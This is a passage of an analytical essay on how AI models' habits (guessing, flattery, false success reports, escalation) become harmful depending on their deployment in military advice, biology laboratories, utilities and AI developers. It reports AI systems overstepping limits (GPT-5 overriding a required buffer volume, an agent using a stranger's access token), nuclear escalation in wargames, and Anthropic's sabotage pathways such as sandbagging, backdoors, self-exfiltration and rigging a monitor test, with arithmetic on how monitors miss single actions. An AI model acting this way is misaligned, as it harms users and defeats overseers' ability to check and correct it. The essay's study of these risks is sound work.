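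No model chose any of the eight concessions available to it, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. In open-ended games, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to every rival. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches against the other models. Someone who watched only the open-ended games would have called it too passive. Payne concedes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

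GPT-5.2 described its expanded nuclear campaign as "controlled but decisive" and strictly limited to military targets. Such a description doesn't matter in a game, because the software acts on the model's choice, but a tired minister given an options paper might read only the description.

### From a game to real advice

Payne's models played leaders whom nobody could overrule. An adviser's recommendation passes through at least one person, and the figures don't measure how often that person would have followed it. Every game also produced a winner, and a model that is trying to win may refuse concessions that it would recommend to a real government with voters, allies and cities to lose. The role descriptions gave one of the two powers a risk-tolerant leadership style, which may explain some of the recklessness.

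The sample is also small. Each model appears 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Even if the games were independent, Claude's record of no all-out wars would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

No people played the same games, so the results can't show that models are more warlike than human leaders. Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that did compare models with people. It found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen and colleagues, however, cite wargame research in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

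Comparisons within a study are more useful than its absolute rates. GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines, which is a good reason to test a model that advises armed forces under time pressure. To measure the effect of the model's advice, an evaluator would also have to give some serving officials papers written by the model, give others papers on the same crisis written by human staff, and compare the two groups' decisions.

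### Whether people follow the advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Both have led to deaths. In 2003 an error in the Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people, partly because crews routinely deferred to the automated settings. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

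Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation, described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was sometimes wrong. After AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20% of the time, those with a little more background 25%, and those with the most 16%. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so there is little data on people with the most background.

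These rates mix good advice with bad, so they don't show how often people catch bad advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring this. They ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. After adjusting for differences such as background in AI, they estimate that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

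These figures probably understate how many errors got through. Kahn and colleagues say that they kept only cases in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But their number of trials is almost exactly what the design would produce if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. If so, the 18.2% leaves out people who had already made the AI's mistake themselves and simply kept their answer. A rough catch rate is then

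c ≈ q − f

where q is the share of people whose first answer was right and f is the share who abandoned it for the AI's wrong one. In the practice rounds, the public was right 52% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, and the cadets 77%. If they did equally well in the test, c is about 34% for the public and 69% for the cadets. Of that 35-point gap, 25 points come from the cadets' skill at recognising aircraft and only 10 from their greater resistance to bad advice.

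That estimate is crude because the test rounds were timed and the practice rounds were not. Still, it suggests that readers catch a machine's errors largely because they can do the task without it. A minister who receives an estimate of a rival's missile stocks usually can't work out the figure independently. The aircraft task also had a correct answer and no consequences, whereas a policy recommendation may never turn out clearly right or wrong.

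Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as sensible calibration, which is reasonable if the description is accurate. But a test of aircraft recognition would not measure the adviser's tendency to flatter, and an official may not ask what the testing covered.

Making a model more reliable can also make people worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a developer cuts a model's error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and its readers relax and catch only 50% of errors instead of 90%. The share of outputs that are wrong and get through falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, so the expected harm only halves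 even though the model makes a tenth as many errors.

### What governments have deployed

Most military decision-support systems are still in research and development, according to Kahn and colleagues, but armed forces have fielded some. The United States' Maven Smart System combines computer vision, machine learning and data to help identify targets. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Israel used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

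These systems provide information and recommendations, and a person makes the decision. They are not all language models, so studies of chatbots apply to them only loosely. The human decision can come before the recommendation. Early reports said that operators had only seconds to review Lavender's recommendations, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong and that its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If a commander sets a confidence threshold in advance, it affects every recommendation that follows, and even an alert operator can't easily correct for one that is too low.

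With Maven, 20 people in one US Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had over 2,000. Each person therefore covers about a hundred times as much work and, unless the software also does much of the checking, has far less time to question any single target.

Governments seem to have started using language models largely for paperwork and planning. Jensen and colleagues report that the US State Department has set up a hub that encourages employees to try AI in diplomatic work, and that the Department of Defense is pursuing AI for decision support and scenario planning. Drafting text for a diplomat is a modest role for a model, but the stakes rise when the draft becomes a cable that an ambassador acts on.

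Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI system an official title. In September 2025, its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, previously a virtual assistant on the state's online services portal, as minister for public procurement. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella, so legal authority stayed with a human politician. Diella's actual power depends on how officials use it. It has a clerk's role if it only checks bids for missing documents, but it effectively decides who wins if officials must award the contract to the bidder it ranks first, even if a human signs it. Maven has no such title but may well have more influence over matters of life and death.

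### How pressure widens a model's position

A model's position can also change after deployment without anyone reviewing the change. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that wars encourage governments to give AI systems riskier kinds of access and authority. A government that feels threatened values speed, scale and autonomy more, so it may give a system access to secret data, then the ability to issue commands, and then permission to act without approval. They think their argument is strongest for fragile states in long wars, where the government has lost administrators and analysts and uses AI to replace them.

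The same steps that are a concern with a system that has hidden objectives would also raise the stakes of ordinary flattery or a leaning towards escalation. Pressure may affect several factors in the formula at once. Staff consult the model more often, which raises N, and have less time to check its work, which lowers c. If GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is any guide, p may rise as well. If a crisis doubles each of N, p and 1 − c, expected harm rises eightfold before the government grants any new permission.

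Kempkey and colleagues call this part of their paper its most speculative and do not quantify the effect. It depends on the warring states obtaining highly capable AI, and the paper gives reasons why it could be small or even reversed. Commanders may become more cautious with unpredictable systems when an error could lose a battle. Governments may keep human approval, audits and the power to override, in which case a wider affordance need not mean less control. AI might even strengthen a weak administration by improving its records and reducing corruption.

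The risk depends heavily on whether the model assists the existing staff or replaces them. A ministry that keeps its analysts can still produce its own missile estimate and notice when the model's figure is wrong. If it has let them go, the minister can still reject the figure but no longer has anyone who can judge whether it is right.

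## Models in biology laboratories

In a biology laboratory, experiments expose many of a model's mistakes, even when nobody has read the protocol carefully. Biologists often learn within days that the model's advice was bad, because the cells die or the test comes out blank, whereas a minister who takes a model's advice may never learn whether it was good.

An experiment tests whether a protocol works, but not whether it is safe. Suppose a model wrongly tells a student that they can put a tube straight from liquid nitrogen into a warm water bath without wearing a face shield. The cells thaw perfectly, so nobody learns that the advice was bad until a tube bursts.

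The share of a protocol's errors that survive into later work can depend heavily on the kind of error. If a researcher catches half of the errors by reading the protocol, and the experiment exposes nine in ten of the rest, 5% survive. But when the errors are missing precautions, the experiment exposes none of them, and 50% survive.

### From questions to robots

Language models occupy several positions in biology, which differ in who checks the output and what must still happen before it has a physical effect.

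| What the model does | Who checks the output | What physical barrier remains |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | The person who asked, if anyone | That person needs a laboratory, materials and skill |
| Drafts a protocol | Whoever carries it out and, in a well-run laboratory, a supervisor | Someone has to obtain the materials and perform each step |
| Troubleshoots for a trained scientist | The scientist, who can often judge the answer | The scientist has to act on it, but the materials are already on the bench |
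| Chooses and runs experiments on automated equipment | Software before the run and staff after it | The machines can use only what staff have loaded and programmed |

The physical barrier weakens from the top of the table to the bottom, but the checking doesn't weaken steadily with it. A trained scientist is much better at catching errors than a beginner following a protocol, so a model's bad habit could do less harm when it helps a scientist troubleshoot than when it drafts a protocol for a beginner.

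When a model makes up a missing detail and states it confidently, a student may lose a mark on an exam question. In a laboratory protocol, an invented concentration wastes reagents and time. An invented detail about a precaution, such as which chemicals to keep apart or when to use a fume hood, can injure people. A scientist will usually notice an absurd concentration, but a robot will dispense whatever amount it is given. Even a scientist may not question a safety detail about an unfamiliar machine.

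Expertise gives less protection against a model that agrees too readily. Suppose a scientist is convinced that a bad batch of nutrient medium is killing her cultures. The pattern of deaths suggests contamination, but the model endorses her theory and helps her order a new batch. Her expertise doesn't catch the error because she made it herself, and she loses a few weeks. If she had planned to handle infectious samples on an open bench and the model had agreed, she could have become ill.

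False reports of success matter most near the bottom of the table, because a chatbot that only answers questions has no laboratory work to misreport. If a model that runs equipment reports a good yield when there was none, the team wastes money following it up. If the model reports that a sterilising cycle finished when the cycle had stopped early, the next person may handle live material without protection.

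These habits could start an epidemic only if the laboratory held or was making something that spreads between people. The error would also have to affect containment, and the remaining safeguards, many of which biosafety rules require, would have to fail before anyone noticed. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. They are not independent if the same model writes the procedure, fills in the checklist and reports the result. The same error could then defeat all three, and the chance of that could be closer to one in a hundred.

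### Questions about hazards

Models have done worse at spotting hazards for themselves than at answering multiple-choice questions about them. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. GPT-4o answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a scenario, none scored above 70%. They averaged 70% on the most common hazards but only 53% on the dangers of operating something improperly.

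GPT-4o mini scored highest on that task, partly because it listed more hazards, so more of them matched the answer key. When every model had to list the same number, it scored lower than GPT-4o. A student in the middle of an experiment might prefer a shorter list.

These scores mostly measure capability, since a model can't warn of a danger it can't identify. But when Zhou and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on the multiple-choice questions, the most common problem was misplaced safety priorities, and even GPT-4o sometimes underestimated the need for protective equipment. If a model has the relevant knowledge but routinely plays down precautions, the problem is its disposition, and the benchmark wasn't designed to separate that from a lack of capability. The tested models are also from the generation of GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are a poor guide to the models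 that laboratories use in late 2026.

The same study surveyed graduate student researchers at the University of Notre Dame. More than 10% regularly used language models for experimental design and details, and more than 30% rated their trust in the suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5. Zhou and colleagues call this moderate to high trust, though 3 is only the midpoint of the scale. Even so, N is not negligible.

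Models did better in biology and physics scenarios than in chemistry. Ranking biology as the top domain because of pandemics would therefore have drawn attention away from chemistry, where these models were more likely to overlook an ordinary accident.

### Novices at the bench

The best evidence about people who follow a model's instructions comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that mimic the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence, working with a virus that researchers routinely use to carry genes into cells. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.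 Nobody gave the participants a protocol or told them which items in the inventory they needed.

Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without access (6.6%). In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results across tasks and estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect may therefore have been anywhere from a slight reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. Because so few people finished the core sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing it.

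The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells, where 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. In nearly every procedure they reached more of the intermediate steps, but this rarely led them to complete it.

The trial measured how much the models helped and did not measure misalignment, but it does show the effects of bad answers in this position. The models frequently produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others, but they requested the right ones at about the same rate. Someone with two weeks' experience or less is unlikely to spot a plausible wrong reagent. Such mistakes usually showed up in the experiment, because participants could send off the DNA they had assembled and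 get its sequence back within 24 hours.

The wrong answers could come from a habit of guessing or from a lack of knowledge. An evaluator could start to tell which by counting how often the wrong answers included expressions of doubt, which might be possible from the trial's chat logs.

Participants also seem to have learned from their failures. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

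Participants in the trial had safety training, so a missing precaution in a model's answer was less likely to hurt them than to hurt someone working alone. They also had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which removed barriers that a person outside an institution would face. The estimate of 1.4 therefore doesn't measure the change in anyone's chance of making a weapon. It may also be too low for newer models and for people who have become better at using them.

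### Trained scientists

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can get more from a model because they ask better questions and reject its wrong suggestions. This may explain why demonstrations with trained researchers have looked better than the trial. Developers now build models for such users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology research model available only to trusted users, namely qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners.

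Restricting access in this way keeps out many people who might misuse the model, and those who remain are better at noticing an invented reagent. They also have equipment and materials that a novice lacks, so the errors they miss can do more damage. In the formula, both c and h rise, so expected harm could rise or fall. If scientists miss 10% of errors and novices miss 80%, but an error does twenty times as much harm in the scientists' laboratory, the same habit would do two and a half times as much expected harm there.

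### An automated laboratory

Laboratory robots can carry out a model's suggestions, so the model doesn't have to wait for a person to do it. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments on plates with 384 tiny wells, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next batch.

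After six rounds and 480 plates, a gram of the test protein cost $422, compared with $698 in the best earlier report. Part of the reduction came from Ginkgo's staff, who improved the DNA and the cell extract during the experiments.

GPT-5 had narrow control. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots and prepared and loaded the reagents. Software checked each design against a list of available reagents and permitted volumes before a robot could run it. When GPT-5 identified variation of more than 40% between repeat measurements, staff reformulated some of the solutions and tested them by hand. Staff also bought the new reagents GPT-5 suggested if they were commercially available.

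Two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws that the team discovered only after running them. In one, GPT-5 overrode the required volume of a buffer to make room for other ingredients. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in the wells, so they produced no protein. The loss was trivial because a plate normally holds less than 8 millilitres of liquid in total, but the same error in software that set doses for patients could kill someone.

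Smith and colleagues conclude that hallucinations were quite rare. Two in 480 is about 0.4%, but that counts only the flawed designs that got past the software. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed the checks, so GPT-5 must have proposed faulty designs more often than that. A poor design without an obvious flaw would also be hard to tell from an experiment designed in good faith that had a low yield.

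The buffer error resembles the oversteps of coding agents because GPT-5 pursued its goal by getting around a fixed requirement. The team then tightened the software to reject the same design in future. Like Railway's 48-hour undo, this raises c without changing p.

The set-up left little room for false reports of success. An instrument measured the protein, every plate included controls, and the team retested the best recipes from one round in larger vessels, some of them by hand. If GPT-5 had described a failed plate as a success, the measurements would have contradicted it. This protection works only if the model can't control the measurements.

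OpenAI says such systems are attractive because they are fast, and progress in much of life science depends on how quickly researchers can repeat experiments. Smith and colleagues expect autonomous laboratories to increasingly replace ordinary laboratory work within a few years. To work even faster, a laboratory could let the model write the robots' instructions, order reagents and declare its own results valid, but each change would remove a check that the Ginkgo team kept.

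### What the biological thresholds measure

Developers also rate their models for biological danger, but these ratings concern misuse by people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. Anthropic (2026) explains elsewhere that a model with CB-1 capabilities could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. For CB-2, the company looks at whether a model could stand in for rare human experts.

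Both thresholds measure misuse uplift, or how much a model adds to what a person with harmful aims could do. They don't measure disposition, which includes what the model tends to do for a user with honest aims. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. A model can contribute to that kind of harm by doing exactly what its user asks. At Ginkgo, the users had honest aims, and the fault was in the design GPT-5 gave them.

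A bad habit can even improve a model's risk rating. The system card says that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below CB-2, and that these limit its ability to replace scarce experts. *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on an earlier system card, reports that the weaknesses Anthropic cited for that model included unproductive checking of its own work and poor judgement about a task's scope. Similarly, a model that confidently invents reagents is less useful to a weapon maker but more dangerous to a technician. If its developer fixed this, the model would be safer in a hospital laboratory but might move closer to the CB-2 threshold.

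The rating can also change because the developer has redefined the threat, even if the model is the same. *Claude Opus 4.8*, another commentary, objects that Anthropic narrowed its description of the threat from novel weapons. The description used to cover significant help to people with harmful aims in general, but now covers only the replacement of scarce expertise, so fewer models will meet it. This is a reasonable complaint about a misuse threshold, but a laboratory couldn't learn from either description how often the model guesses.

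Anthropic assesses a model's disposition separately. The Opus 5.5 system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than recent ones to take hard-to-reverse actions or exceed the limits set for it. Anthropic also tests for the three habits discussed here, and its summary for a sibling model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, covers making up facts, agreeing with users too readily and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on seven of eight kinds of misleading behaviour but gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions.

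The summary reports no separate results for laboratory work. Someone deciding whether to let the model run a sterilising cycle therefore has to rely on a biological rating that doesn't cover how the model tends to behave, and on general scores that may not predict its behaviour when it operates the equipment.

### One domain or several?

Anthropic's safeguards already vary by area of biology and by user. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) says that organisations can apply to a verification programme if the restrictions impede their biological research.

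Sorting by subject makes sense for misuse. Instructions for a weapon are dangerous wherever the model produces them, because a person can copy them from a chat window and take them to a laboratory.

If a model invents an incubation time, the harm depends on whether somebody uses it and what they are incubating. A model that guesses equally often about a student's revision notes, a yeast culture, a plate of Ginkgo's protein mixtures and a freezer of dangerous viruses would pose very different risks in each case, though all four belong to biology. Biology is therefore too broad to treat as a single domain when describing a model's dispositions. Even virology is too broad, because it includes both multiple-choice quizzes and work with live samples.

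A task's subject can also suggest the wrong kind of harm. In May, an OpenAI agent used a stranger's access token while looking for a protein database. Its task would have counted as biology in a ranking by domain, and a biologist checking it for dangerous science might well have approved it.

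## Assessments that combine disposition and deployment: Apollo Research's framework and developers' risk reports

A reviewer of the protein-database task would have been more likely to see the problem if they had asked what the agent could reach from its machine. Stix and colleagues build their DAP framework from questions like this. It covers a system's deployment context (its intended use and specific environment), affordances, and permissions.

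Suppose a water utility wants an agent to schedule maintenance. The agent reads sensor data and service records, decides which pumps and valves need attention, and books crews to visit them.

### Three steps for a water utility

The assessor first decides whether the deployment context is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues give critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. This agent qualifies because it works in a drinking-water system, even though booking crews is clerical work. The assessor then looks for failures that could cascade through connected systems, whether or not those systems use AI. For example, the agent might take a pump out of service on the day that the electricity company plans to cut power to the backup station, though each schedule looks fine by itself.

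The assessor next asks whether the task requires each affordance. The supplier may offer a link to the control system so that the agent can close a valve before the crew arrives. The agent can book crews without this link, so the utility should leave it out. For each remaining affordance, the assessor considers every action it would allow and what harm could follow. The work-order system lets its users postpone jobs, cancel them or mark them as done, as well as create them. If the agent marks an inspection as done when no crew has visited, a failing chlorine pump could go unnoticed for months.

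Permissions then limit what the agent may do with the affordances it keeps. Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the permissions its task requires, so it could create and move jobs but not cancel or close them. The utility also has to weigh the benefits of broader permissions against the loss of human oversight. An engineer who must approve all 2,000 jobs a month may soon approve them without reading them. The utility might therefore let the agent book meter replacements by itself and save the engineer's attention for jobs that shut down drinking-water equipment.

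Stix and colleagues also want assessors to prepare for future systems that could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances or permissions. A night operator shouldn't have the authority to give the agent the control-system password, even if the agent's request is plausible.

### Why the framework leaves the model out

None of these steps requires testing the model. Sharkey and colleagues also trace a system's effects to its capabilities and propensities, but Stix and colleagues work only from external factors because they think researchers don't yet understand well enough how the internal ones contribute to loss of control. The experiments with tools give this view some support, since a model's refusals in chat did not reliably predict its behaviour as an agent. It is much easier for a utility to find out what its agent's password gives access to than how often the agent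 guesses.

They also argue that good dispositions would not be enough. They expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI systems into more critical work, with broader access, until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". In this state, AI systems have, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", which occurs without misalignment. Even if researchers solved alignment, pure malfunctions "might still occasionally occur", because they are difficult to rule out in advance.

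That claim is modest and hard to dispute. Stix and colleagues go on to conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, and here a lot depends on the time allowed. If the chance of a trigger is q in any year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in t years is

1 − (1 − q)^t

If q is 1%, this is about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the likelihood of any scenario, so the utility can't use their argument to judge how soon to worry. But the argument is a good reason to keep the restrictions on a model that has passed every alignment test.

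Most of the water agent's failures would be far less than catastrophic. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by severity (how many people they affect, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as human extinction. A missed inspection that leads to a burst main would be a deviation. Contamination across a large city's water supply might be bounded loss of control.

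### Different models, same assessment

Suppose the utility can choose between two models. One guesses at a missing service record in one job out of 10,000, and the other in one out of 100. If there are 2,000 jobs a month and the engineer and the crews catch 90% of the errors, the first model would produce about one uncaught error every four years and the second would produce two every month. Both models would have the same deployment context, affordances and permissions, so they would get the same assessment under the framework.

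The assessor also loses a guide to which restrictions matter most. Three models with different bad habits would each need a different safeguard:

| Model's tendency | Likely failure at the utility | Restriction that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses instead of checking | Leaves a worn pump off the schedule because it assumed a recent service | The software rejects any decision that doesn't cite a service record |
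| Claims unfinished work is done | Reports an inspection that never happened | Only the crew can close a job |
| Agrees too readily | Endorses an engineer's wish to postpone a costly repair | A second engineer decides without seeing the first one's opinion |

An assessor who knew nothing about the model would probably still find the restriction on closing jobs by considering every possible action. The flattering model is harder to catch this way because it stays within its permissions.

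Still, an assessment that ignores the model has advantages. If the supplier replaces the model with a newer version, the rule that only crews close jobs will work just as well. A utility that relaxed its rules because the old model was careful would have to redo its assessment. Leaving disposition out therefore makes sense when the utility decides what the agent should never be able to do, but much less sense when it chooses a model or decides whether the engineer can stop approving jobs.

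### Anthropic's risk reports

Developers have the evidence about disposition that the framework omits, and Anthropic's risk reports assess it together with access and safeguards. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first of these, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. They assessed the risk that the company's models would autonomously take harmful actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged this risk to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

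Anthropic's full pilot report (2025) examines several pathways by which a model's actions could lead to catastrophe. For each pathway, it considers how much reassurance comes from the model's limited capabilities, its goals and propensities, the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour, and any factors specific to that pathway. The pathways focus on use inside Anthropic or a major government, where the company thought a model was likely to have the most powerful affordances. The choice of pathways therefore depended on deployment position.

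By February 2026, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 listed eight pathways. A model might sandbag (deliberately underperform) across a wide range of safety research, or sabotage particular projects. It might hide backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use, or poison those models' training data. It might copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or keep running inside the company without authorisation. It might also sabotage research at other well-resourced AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

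Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, shortened the list to six pathways. It left out the risks from external use because Anthropic had released the model only to a small set of outside customers and judged that this reduced those risks enough. A model that flatters the ministry it advises would have been one of the omitted risks. A general release would have required restoring the omitted pathways to the assessment, even though the model's weights would have been the same. Limited release lowers N, the number of occasions for harm, but not necessarily h, because a few selected customers may give a model more powerful access than the general public would.

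### One pathway worked through

According to the same update, a pathway leads to harm only if a model attempts the harmful action and the attempt succeeds. To rate a pathway, Anthropic therefore assesses alignment to estimate the risk of an attempt, and monitoring and security to estimate the risk that it would succeed. These risks are roughly p and 1 − c in the formula for expected harm.

Take the pathway in which a model undermines a particular piece of safety research. Suppose a researcher asks Mythos Preview to test a new monitor that looks for deception in other models. Mythos removes the hardest examples from the test, the monitor gets an excellent score, and the company relies on it for the next generation of models. (The scenario is invented, but the pathway and the findings about Mythos are Anthropic's.)

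The model would first have to be inclined to rig the test. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos had dangerous, coherent goals, but it had seen the model willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks, and had seen earlier versions actively cover up their actions in rare cases. So Mythos was unlikely to rig the test to help some future AI escape oversight, and more likely to rig it to finish the task if the monitor kept failing. Anthropic counts both cases because it considers misaligned actions that raise the risk of later harm, whether or not the model intends to raise it.

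The limits on Mythos's access provide little reassurance about this pathway. Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for research, model training and security, sometimes with little human interaction. Mythos had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions the company was worried about. Anthropic concedes that it couldn't rule out any pathway based on limited affordances alone.

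The remaining factor is what might stop the attempt. Anthropic automatically scans records of the model's activity, restricts what the model can do in some settings, and has code changes reviewed. It also argues that the model isn't good enough at hiding a plan. Such safeguards work best against harm that takes many steps. If monitors have a chance q of catching each attempt, the chance that they miss all of m independent attempts is (1 − q)^m. With q at 20%, a plan that takes 20 attempts goes unnoticed only about 1% of the time, while a single act goes unnoticed 80% of the time. The pilot report had made the same distinction qualitatively, giving strong reassurance about extended plans and less about one-off actions.

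Removing the hardest examples from a test might take only one action. The attempts also may not be independent, because a monitor that can't recognise this kind of tampering will miss 20 attempts as easily as one.

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model seemed better aligned than its predecessors, but expected harm could still rise because it was more capable and staff used it more autonomously.

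Anthropic's "very low" rating covers only very large increases in the likelihood of major harms from future, more powerful AI, such as an increase of half or more in the chance of a global catastrophe. It excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people. The loss of PocketOS's database would be far too small to count, as would anything the water agent did short of a disaster, so customers can't use the rating to judge the risk of ordinary accidents. Stix and colleagues treat pure malfunctions as one of two possible triggers for loss of control, but Anthropic's pathways leave them out.

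### How the rating rose to "low"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) called this threat "sabotage". By August the company called it "misalignment in high-stakes settings", a name that includes both the disposition and the deployment position. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August report raised the risk rating from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release.

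The August report also turns the reasoning into something close to a formula. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes its central steps. Anthropic divides the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is "pervasive" (it appears across a broad range of inputs), and unknown misalignment that depends on the context. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

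These factors correspond loosely to p, h and 1 − c, except that their probability is that the misalignment exists at all, whereas p is how often it shows.

thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition and useful only if somebody can measure the factors. That is fair, though it does help a critic to see which factor an argument depends on. In this case, much depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they couldn't misbehave while evading the company's oversight. If they could, the absence of bad behaviour in the records would be much weaker evidence that the disposition is absent.

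Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that depends on context than about the pervasive kind, but still expects little harm from it. Another of thezvi's objections is that the model might misbehave specifically when it is confident it isn't in a test, or when it has a lot to gain. Sonnet 4.5 interfered with its rival mainly when the software listed that option and its payoff. If a high-stakes position itself brings out the bad behaviour, p and h rise together, and multiplying their averages understates the risk.

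For example, suppose a model misbehaves on one occasion in 10,000 in 99% of its work, where an uncaught lapse costs $100, and on one in 100 in the remaining 1%, where it costs $1 million. Multiplying the average rate (about 0.0002) by the average cost (about $10,100) gives an expected harm of about $2 per occasion. The true figure is about $100, because the model misbehaves more often where lapses cost more. An assessor therefore has to calculate the expected harm in each position separately before adding the results.

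Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. thezvi disagrees, arguing that ruling out eight chosen pathways doesn't rule out others, especially when the assessors have designed their defences with those eight in mind. He cites the events that led up to the Hugging Face break-in, in which much of the harm was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. The criticism seems right to me, but it applies to any list of scenarios, including the one a water utility would draw up.

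Anthropic's own claims still implied a very low risk, but the company raised the rating to "low" because it was less certain of those claims. It had not measured an increase in any risk factor. In a later system card, Anthropic again attributes the rating to increased uncertainty after the incidents. The company kept the rating at "low" for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, and thezvi tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

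### Misalignment that spreads during use

Companies usually test a model's alignment before they deploy it. *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this misses the most plausible near-term route to a consistently hostile AI. A model could start out largely benign and pass its tests honestly. Then one copy, given an unusually ambitious task, might adopt a dangerous goal and spread it to other copies through shared code, the internet or, if the copy is skilled enough, the company's own servers. Redwood cites the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X as a case of an odd trait spreading during deployment.

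Even limited spread between sessions can multiply the number of cases. Suppose each affected session leads on average to R further ones before anybody cleans up. If R is below 1, one original case produces an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, so an R of 0.5 doubles the number and an R of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If R is 1 or more, the number can keep growing until somebody intervenes. A test before deployment can at best measure the rate of original cases.

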